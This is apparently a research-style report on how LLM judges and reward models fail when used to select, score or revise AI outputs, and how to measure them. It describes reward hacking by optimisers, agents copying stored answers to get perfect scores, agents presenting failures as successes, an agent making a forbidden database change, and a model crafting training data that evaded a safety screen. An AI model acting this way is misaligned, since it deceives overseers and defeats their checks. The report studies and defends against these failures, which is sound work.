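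A real scorer's highest scores can be very reliable on one task and unreliable on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the outputs of many judges and reward models into a single score. On MATH-500, choosing the candidate with Weaver's highest score succeeded on 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for selection by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA's science questions, it succeeded on only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for calling a single judge once per candidate.

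### Which errors cause the decline

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend the analysis to continuous scores. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at that rank. The expected quality of the output is then:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor N u^(N−1) shifts weight towards the highest ranks as N grows. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q decreases somewhere, and in practice, its shape at the highest ranks is what matters.

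Whether V eventually falls as the pool grows depends on the judge's errors. If they follow the same bell curve for every candidate, V never falls, because huge errors are so rare that a very high score remains good evidence of quality. If huge errors are more common, one such error becomes the most likely explanation for an extreme score, and the winner of a large enough pool is no better than a random pick. The winner can even be worse than a random pick if the judge makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones.

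Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a similar case for answers that are simply right or wrong. They treat the scores of right answers and of wrong answers as two bell curves. In a small pool, the group with the higher average usually wins. In a large pool, the group with the wider spread wins, since it produces the most extreme scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, success first rises and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

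n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.5, and about 260 when they are 1.0 and 1.3. Two judges that look similar on ordinary tests could therefore have very different safe pool sizes.

The two groups disagree about how often this happens. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which they take as evidence that overoptimisation is frequent. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than answers in general in only six combinations, all of which involved writing short programs. One reward model did best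 with two candidates and did 5.9 points worse with 32. For three others, any selection made results worse, by up to 17.1 points. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model does not by itself prevent the problem.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a wider spread among wrong answers predicts an eventual decline, but n* may lie far beyond 32 candidates. Gui and colleagues also prove that a rising curve gives no certainty about pools larger than the one measured. Moderate pools therefore seem safe for most tasks outside code, while very large ones remain risky. Most of this evidence comes from reward models. Judges that give whole-number scores produce many ties, so some selections would be random picks among the top-rated candidates.

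### How far to search

Overoptimisation was a known problem in training before it became one in selection. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the gap between a reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Researchers have more recently studied how many candidates a system should draw and whether it should choose the one with the top score.

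Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared best-of-N with a better generator that the system would like to match. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that the quality lost relative to that generator is at most:

C/N + √N × ε

Here C measures how rarely the actual generator writes answers like those of the better one, and ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary candidates. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the scorer badly overrates. If such an answer appears once in 1,000 candidates on average, it barely affects ε, but a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding it. The two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), so a search four times as large is worthwhile only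 if the typical error falls to an eighth of its previous value. This guarantee is for the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which large searches do fail, but the proof does not imply that every scorer has such a flaw.

They also tested four reward models on school mathematics, with 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

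| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Huang and colleagues propose cautious selection as a remedy. It calculates a threshold from the scores in the pool, gives each candidate above it a weight proportional to its distance from the threshold, and draws the output at random using those weights. An abnormally high score therefore raises a candidate's chance of being selected but does not guarantee it. A separate setting controls how cautious the selection is, so N can grow without making it greedier. In the table, using a better reward model helped much more than applying cautious selection to a bad one. Cautious selection greatly improved the results with the weakest reward model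 but made almost no difference with the two strongest, even though Huang and colleagues had picked its best setting for each.

Other researchers doubt that so much caution is necessary. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that it means rejecting answers that are slightly unusual but truly better. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to how the earlier proof, which Block co-wrote, measured error. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so they count how often the scorer puts two typical answers in the wrong order. They judge the output by how often it beats a typical answer. By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be. It still overoptimises when N is too large, and they propose a simple variant that provably does not.

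A pipeline could also stop sampling earlier. Gui and colleagues used half of each task's questions to pick a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with unreliable top scores, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, raised it by almost as much. Setting the limit requires answers already known to be right or wrong. Yano and colleagues avoid this by fitting two bell curves to the scores as they arrive, treating the curve with the higher average as the right answers, and stopping when the estimated n* has passed. Their rule saved computation and improved accuracy where overoptimisation occurred. It would fail on questions where the wrong answers have the higher average score.

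Softer selection does not fully solve the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions, with separate scores for safety and task success. As the pool of candidates grew, the winner more often had an over-optimistic score. Softening the selection among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single degree of softness was best for both safety and success.

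### Errors that compound over rounds

The judge's mistakes accumulate in a revision loop because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, whereas a best-of-N search makes only one choice.

Suppose that 30% of proposed changes improve the work by one unit and 70% make it worse by one unit. A judge that accepts 90% of the improvements and a share f of the harmful changes produces an expected change per round of:

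0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × f = 0.27 − 0.7f

| Judge | f | Expected change per round | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.20 | +0.13 | +2.6 |
| With shared errors | 0.44 | −0.04 | −0.8 |
| With shared errors and self-preference | 0.49 | −0.07 | −1.5 |

The 0.44 is the earlier figure for a judge that cannot detect 30% of its generator's errors, and the last row assumes that self-preference adds five points. At f = 0.39, the loop neither improves nor worsens the work on average. A judge with a slightly higher f is still useful for a single choice, because it accepts improvements twice as often as harmful changes. In a loop, it gradually makes the work worse while accepting more than half of the proposals and recording each as progress.

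The share of proposals that help is also likely to fall as the work gets better, because the easy improvements come first. With f at 0.20, the loop starts to do damage once fewer than about 18% of proposals are improvements. The web-page agent followed this pattern. Its first three edits raised signups, and its next three lowered them. Even if the judge stays the same, a loop can therefore be worth running for five rounds but harmful if run for fifteen.

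The calculation treats f as fixed, but a generator that receives the judge's feedback can learn what the judge accepts, and f then rises from round to round.

### A field study of prompt-revision loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops on real work, mostly reviewing contracts and compliance documents. Each candidate was one model's revision of another model's prompt. The system ran the revised prompt on a set of test cases and kept it if the score did not fall. Wahi lists eleven ways in which the score was misleading.

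In an early prototype, the loop was supposed to improve a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. One proposed change replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference. The measured error fell to 0.92, so the loop chose the prompt with no rubric. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, although the paper's tally of automatic rejections also lists the incident.

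A wrong label caused a different kind of damage. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as an error. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A label that would have lowered the agent's score by one point on one case in an ordinary evaluation therefore made the agent permanently less capable.

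The loop found an error that nobody had planted in the judge that compared the agent's explanations with a reviewer's. This judge favoured certain technical terms, so the optimiser began every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects did not change.

Some agents scored well without having to please the judge, by copying expected answers that earlier runs had stored in files they could access. One agent scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts this way, but 68.1% without file access. Wahi discovered the copying because the expected answer for one test case wrongly called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score suggests copying.

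Improving the judge's instructions did little. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric left exact agreement with the reference ratings between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than at the start. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. (A model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so this is only partly agreement with people.)

### Putting mechanical checks above the judge

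Wahi's answer was to take the final decision away from the judge. A proposed change now has to pass three gates:

1. A program rejects changes with too many edits or examples, instructions to read files or run commands, or a broken output format.
2. A judge, called the Teacher, reads the change and assesses whether it states a general rule or merely memorises a test case.
3. The system applies the change, runs the tests again and reverses it if the pass rate falls.

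The Teacher can never overrule a mechanical rejection. The order also saves tokens, since the first gate uses almost none and the Teacher's review uses thousands, while a full test run uses tens of millions.

In about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed the first gate and gained the Teacher's approval but made the results worse, and a loop that relied on the Teacher alone would have kept them. One of the six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The text the Teacher read was plausible but didn't show how it would affect the agent.

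The gates leave several gaps. The third relies on the labels and, for some tasks, on a judge's scoring. If a label is wrong, deleting correct tax rules to match it raises the pass rate, so a new test run would confirm the change. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only the phrasings its writers thought of. Wahi also found no mechanical fix for misplaced priorities. In one case, an agent reported an illegal 36-month contract term, but a judge failed it for not reporting a stray semicolon in the same clause.

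Retries make the Teacher a weaker check. After a rejection, the optimiser may revise its proposal up to three times, with the earlier objections still available to it. A version that passes on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at passing this particular Teacher. Anthropic reported a more serious case in October 2026, in which a model given enough attempts wrote training data that passed a safety screen and still made another model misaligned.

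The number of harmful changes that got through cannot be determined from the 13 interventions, because Wahi did not run the loop without the gates for comparison. The study used one family of models, and most of its test sets had fewer than 20 cases. On the largest set, with 100 cases, the loop worked as intended. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases the loop used and by 10.5 points on the 19 it did not use, and no gate intervened.

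### Selection, training and prompt revision compared

Developers can seek a higher score from a judge by selecting among outputs, training the generator, or revising the generator's prompt. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares the three methods.

Selection can return only what the generator writes, so best-of-N makes any particular output at most N times as likely. If the generator writes a certain overrated answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most once in 625. Training has no such limit and can make that answer the usual one. Wahi shows with a small calculation that selection is still not always the safest of the three, because their order depends on where the judge errs.

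The calculation has five possible outputs with known probabilities and known quality from 0 to 1. One judge overrates two rare, poor outputs. Another overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The unmodified generator has an average quality of 0.31. The table gives each method's best quality and its quality when it pushes the score as far as the example allows. Some of these figures are recalculated from Wahi's numbers.

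| Method | Rare outputs overrated: best | Rare outputs overrated: final | Common output overrated: final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Prompt revision | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Against the first judge, selection does best with eight candidates and falls to 0.35 with 64. Prompt revision holds up because the example limits how far a prompt can shift the outputs. That limit does not help against the second judge, because the bad output is already close to what the generator normally produces. The formulas for training and prompt revision are simple stand-ins, so the ranking of methods does not carry over to real systems. The example does show that a method that changes the outputs only a little can still do a lot of damage if the judge's error lies near the generator's normal behaviour. Hou's finding that training tolerated 10% random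 errors does not contradict this, because random errors favour no particular output.

The methods also differ in how long a mistake lasts. A bad choice by best-of-N spoils one output. A bad instruction affects every later task until somebody removes it. A habit learned in training is stored in the model's weights, where nobody can simply delete it.

One advantage of prompts is that people can read them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised the same model's score on three tasks with exploitable scoring, either by training it or by revising its prompt. In one task, the model had to connect two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible flaw in its chain. A judge read the whole response, so the model could score higher by claiming that every link was sound than by admitting flaws. Among models that often exploited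 the scoring, the revised prompts usually described the trick in plain words, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

When a second model deleted the offending lines from the prompts, the judge's score fell and true quality rose. Biddulph and Carroll had told that model which trick to look for, and in most runs they also encouraged the optimiser to search for exploits. They chose tricks that a model can carry out without reasoning step by step, which are the least likely to show up in its written reasoning.

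## How to measure whether a selector can be trusted

Shared errors, self-preference and overoptimisation all change a selector's acceptance rates, so a team has to measure τ and f on its own work before it can estimate how much of the output will be right. Published figures for a judge's "reliability" often don't include these rates, because people use the word for four different properties.

| Property | How to measure it | What it can miss |
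|---|---|---|
| Repeating its own verdicts | Ask the judge the same question several times | A judge that accepts everything repeats itself perfectly |
| Agreeing with other judges | Compare verdicts on the same candidates | Errors that the judges share |
| Agreeing with people | Compare verdicts with human labels | Failures on hard tasks, if most of the test is easy |
| Picking the right candidate within a task | Compare the judge's choice with the best in the pool | Pools with no good candidate |

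### Repeating a verdict

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common one, and for 28% of the pairs the share exceeded 20%. The answers were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order across trials, so position effects account for some of the differing verdicts. Turning off random sampling in the judges reduced the average share to 2.8% for one and 7.9% for the other.

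Taking several votes also helps. On average, a majority of 11 votes matched the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, though the less stable half of the pairs needed more than 50 votes. But this measures only the judge's consistency, and the 50-vote verdict may be wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement with people can be high just because most verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge and a person each approve a little over 82% of candidates at random. They will agree on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that level, from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), with the same formula as the similarity score of Goel and colleagues:

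Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 85% of candidates, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48.

Norman and colleagues published a large set of such figures in June 2026, based on about 541,000 judgments by their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. They estimate that about a third of MT-Bench verdicts would match by chance, in which case 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because raw agreement excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs, close to the 63.5% that Soumik found when ties counted.

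The choice of test matters as much as the choice of statistic. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Qwen 3 8B, whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, had a kappa of only 0.289 with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

Even for one judge with fixed error rates, kappa changes with the task. The judge in the running example, with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, has a kappa of 0.63 when the generator is right 30% of the time and 0.25 when it is right 5% of the time. Evaluating a selector therefore requires measuring τ and f directly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about a coefficient common in exam research. On answers scored against checklists, the coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts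 and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it described the checklists and not the judge. The judge's error rates were more informative. It accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those present.

### Agreement with other judges and with people

Judges agree more easily about averages than about single answers. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal work at the level of a magistrate, four judges ranked the models almost identically (0.984, where 1 is a perfect match). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which judge is used, but it doesn't show that any of them could pick the better of two answers to the same question.

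Low agreement between judges can also mislead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Gemini had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus but only 0.51 with the judge Kimi. Without human labels, a team might have counted that disagreement against Gemini, which was the best of the three. A majority vote reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

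A judge can reasonably be expected to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers checked software specifications against 852 specific criteria and had a kappa of 0.75 with each other. A single judge had an average kappa of 0.74 with the reviewers, so on criteria like these a judge can do about as well as a second reviewer. Measured agreement also depends on which people the judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

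### Choosing within a task

A selector can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on close calls, which are common in best-of-N. In a classification test in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.2% of items overall but only 57.1% of the ambiguous ones.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well a judge selected among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. A judge can get a good overall correlation by detecting that some prompts get better answers than others, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. This judge achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. On the scale of Maryanskyy and colleagues, that is an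 s of 0.21, far below the 0.567 they estimated a diverse team of generators needs.

The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons, which accounted for much of the problem. In a separate test with two candidates per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement that selection achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

A selector's accuracy on pairs overstates how often best-of-N will succeed, because larger pools are harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound run from a set with four to seven flawed ones than when they scored it against one flawed run at a time. Some drop is inevitable. If its errors were independent, a judge that ranks a sound run above a flawed one 90% of the time would rank it above five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

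### Consistent but wrong: the tau2-bench study

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge with an answer key, with people and with a simple rule. The experiment used tau2-bench, in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent must follow a written policy and can change the company's database. Two agent models attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four safety set-ups, giving 2,160 episodes.

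The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. A company has no answer key for its real customers, so it might have a judge read the conversations instead. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
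|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |

With the benchmark as ground truth, the judge approved 98.5% of correct episodes (τ) and 92.3% of incorrect ones (f), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.07 and a kappa of about 0.07. The judge's approval raised the probability that an episode was correct from 53.4% to 55.0%.

The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key or any automatic verdict. Weighted to represent all the episodes, their labels agreed with the benchmark 81.8% of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, and with the judge 58.4% of the time. A judge that approved every episode would have agreed with their labels 56.8% of the time.

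In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, and the judge passed all 11. In a typical case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place.

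Im then tried using stronger judges, providing longer transcripts and adding the policy document to the prompt. Im had shortened long conversations in the main experiment, but every judge in this table read them in full.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
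| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The comparison makes the rule look better than it is. Its record on forbidden changes is perfect by definition, because the study counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. The rule also uses the answer key to determine whether the task calls for a change, whereas a company would have to work out for each request whether its policy allows one, which is much of the agent's job. People judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 episodes. The rule caught only 24 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy. Most of those the rule missed were changes that the task did call for, but with the wrong content or timing.

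Policy compliance was hard even for people to judge. After the two annotators adopted a narrower definition, their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%. Their kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now labeled more episodes compliant, which made chance agreement more likely. None of the evaluators did better than they would have by always answering "compliant".

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found judges weak on tau2-bench, this time at spotting failures that the agent had presented as successes. If people review the 10% of runs that a small classifier based on word frequencies ranks as most suspicious, they find 72% of these failures. Using the strongest judge's ranking, they find 13%, hardly more than the 10% they would find by picking runs at random. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, which a judge working from a prompt doesn't have.

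Im also tested gates, in which GPT-4.1-mini checked each database change before the agent made it. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes, and gates did not produce a statistically significant reduction. In one episode, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The software that prepared the gate's evidence kept only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950. A measured error rate therefore reflects the whole set-up, including the software that prepares the judge's evidence.

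### Replacing the judge

A new judge changes the pass rate even if the quality of the candidates stays the same. Suppose a team replaces the judge in the running example with one that accepts 70% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. If the generator is still right 30% of the time, the pass rate falls from 41% to 24.5%, which looks like a decline in quality. But the share of accepted candidates that are right rises from 66% to 86%.

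*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products millions of teachers use. A vendor upgraded the model behind one of the company's judges, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to establish that only the measurement had changed. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. A team may therefore not know that it has a new judge.

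Whether upgrading the judge looks worthwhile depends on the benchmark. In the data of Norman and colleagues, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 with GPT-4o to 0.487 with GPT-4.1 and 0.606 with GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench it barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.457. A prompt that works with the old judge may also fail with the new one. In Im's experiment, adding the policy document made almost no difference to the GPT-4.1 models, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the correct episodes.

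### Correcting a measured pass rate

A team that knows τ and f can correct for the judge's errors, because the two rates determine how the pass rate depends on the true rate:

Observed pass rate = true rate × τ + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (observed pass rate − f) / (τ − f)

If a judge passes 80% of outputs, including 95% of the right ones (τ = 0.95) and half of the wrong ones (f = 0.5), the true share of right outputs is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 67%. The formula comes from medical screening, where a test's errors distort estimates of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about τ and f. If people label 100 right and 100 wrong outputs to estimate τ and f, the interval runs from about 57% to 76%, even if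 the judge then scores a very large number of outputs.

Labelling 200 random outputs and ignoring the judge would have given a narrower interval, from about 60% to 73%. A judge therefore saves human labels only if it is accurate enough. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be more than about 85% accurate to save any labels. At 90% accuracy, it saves labels only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and it saves the most, about 44%, when the true rate is 50%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to save labels, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

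The correction is also fragile when τ and f are close. In Im's study they differ by 0.06, so dividing by the difference multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by 16.

Lee and colleagues prove that the method still works if a new batch has a different share of correct outputs, as long as τ and f stay the same. A new generator can break that condition, because its errors may be harder for the judge to detect. Suppose a team measured f at 0.20, but the judge accepts 44% of the new generator's wrong outputs. If 30% of the new generator's outputs are correct, the judge passes 57.8% of them all, and the formula gives an estimate of 54% correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets the judge's error rates differ between parts of the data, which helps if the team knows where they differ.

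The correction also fails on outputs that the same judge has already selected. A retry loop returns only what its judge accepted, so the observed pass rate is 100%. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the formula gives a true rate of 114%.

### Base rates

The share of correct candidates affects how likely a rejected candidate is to be wrong, as well as how likely an accepted one is to be right. The table shows both for the judge in the running example.

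| Candidates that are right | Accepted candidates that are right | Rejected candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% | 47% |
| 98% | 99.5% | 14% |

When nearly all the work is good, most rejections are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates this for models that check citations for fabrications. If 2% of all citations are fabricated, only 4.0% of the citations that GPT-5.1 flags are fabricated, about twice the overall rate.

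MagicSchool had the same problem with 21 judges, each of which looked for one kind of fault in the company's AI products. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 (0.6%) were correct. Rohlfs and colleagues then chose a judge model for each kind of fault and rewrote many rubrics so that only clear, serious problems would fail. For most faults, they also ran the judge several times, up to five, and failed an output only if every run did. The new system raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct. It also caught all 570 blatant faults in a separate test set.

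The improvement is probably real but less certain than the figures suggest, because the team tuned the system on the same 2,482 cases and used fixed rules to help check the earlier flags but checked the later ones entirely by hand. The unanimity rule also makes subtle faults easier to miss. If a judge catches a fault on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this for a queue that guides product changes, but say it would be wrong for front-line moderation. In a pipeline that releases whatever its judge passes, the same rule would raise f.

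### A minimal protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend that teams report kappa, swap the order of answers, repeat each verdict at least three times and test on two different kinds of benchmark. They also advise checking any highly consistent judge for position bias. Google issued similar guidance in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it calls for repeated runs, chance-corrected agreement with experts and at least two judge models. These checks would catch an erratic or lenient judge, but they don't test how well it chooses among candidates for the same task. A minimal protocol for a pipeline would have five steps:

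1. Label a pilot sample. Take tasks from real use, draw as many candidates for each as the pipeline will, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two people should label part of the sample independently, so that the team knows how much agreement to expect from a judge.
2. Report τ and f separately for easy and hard tasks. If the judge accepts none of n wrong candidates, f could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that f is below 0.25%, the level that 95% precision requires on the hard task in the running example, would take about 1,200 wrong candidates without one false acceptance.
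3. Run the selector on each pool of candidates and calculate how much of the possible improvement over a random choice it achieves.
4. Score the final outputs with people or a different judge, because the judges that selected them will overrate them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B or a Qwen3 model to select and GPT-OSS-120B to score. Selection raised the average score by 7.8 points with four candidates and by 17.2 with 40. One of the selecting judges belongs to the same family as the scoring judge, so shared errors could still account for part of that gain.
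5. Measure again whenever the generator changes, using new labels on its own candidates, because the old sample contains only the old generator's mistakes. When the judge, its prompt or the software that prepares its input changes, the existing labelled sample is enough, and the team can run both versions on it before switching.

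## When no human has checked the output

In that protocol, people label only a pilot sample. Once a pipeline is in regular use, an output may go straight from the judge's approval to someone who relies on it. An output is unchecked if people use it before anyone has examined its substance. A pipeline can produce a lot of unchecked output even when a person approves every item, because that person may not have read them.

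### What counts as a human check

The value of a person's approval depends on what that person looked at.

| What the person examined | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The substance of the output | Any fault the person has the time and knowledge to see | Faults that only a test or measurement would reveal |
| A summary | The wrong aim or scope | Anything the summary leaves out |
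| A sample of outputs | A high rate of faults | Individual faults outside the sample |
| The judge's verdict | Objections that are mistaken | Faults the judge did not notice |
| Only the approval button | Nothing | Everything |

A reviewer who reads only the judge's objections can overrule the mistaken ones, which raises the true acceptance rate τ, but cannot lower the false acceptance rate f. Of 100 candidates in the running example, the judge accepts 27 right and 14 wrong ones and rejects 3 right ones. If a reviewer accepted those three as well, the share of accepted candidates that are right would rise only from 66% to 68%. A reviewer who read the 41 accepted candidates and caught half of the wrong ones would raise it from 66% to 79%. On the hard task, the first kind of review raises the share from 19% to 21%, and the second from 19% to 32%.

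### How work goes unread

Most of the evidence comes from software development. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, records who approved and merged each pull request.

Agents can produce more changes than people can read. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At ten minutes per change, reading 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day. In March, when the volume was much lower, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads".

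A judge's approval can also count as a person's. Many teams on GitHub require a certain number of approvals for each pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the company's AI reviewer can supply one of them. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. Copilot's written opinion that a change is ready does not count by itself. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. An administrator who enables both features should check whether Copilot's approval could be the only one on a change that Copilot wrote.

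Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a similar feature, lists several ways in which a change can merge without review by anyone but its author. If the policy requires one person, the author can be that person. If it requires nobody, a change written by a bot can merge without any person having looked at it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes does not start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or model has reviewed. Anthropic advises companies that need a second person's judgment to name people as the "code owners" of every file, require an owner's approval, and keep the owners' login details away from agents, rather than rely on a plain count of approvals.

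People are even less likely to read intermediate results. In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 36% of respondents said they have several agents rework code until it meets internal standards, and only then ask a person to review it. That person sees the last version but not the rejected ones or the reasons for rejecting them. Automated reviewers of research also miss this history when they receive only the finished paper.

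Reviewers may defer to the judge model. A person who knows that it has already examined a change has less reason to examine the change closely, particularly if most earlier warnings were false alarms.

### What developers report

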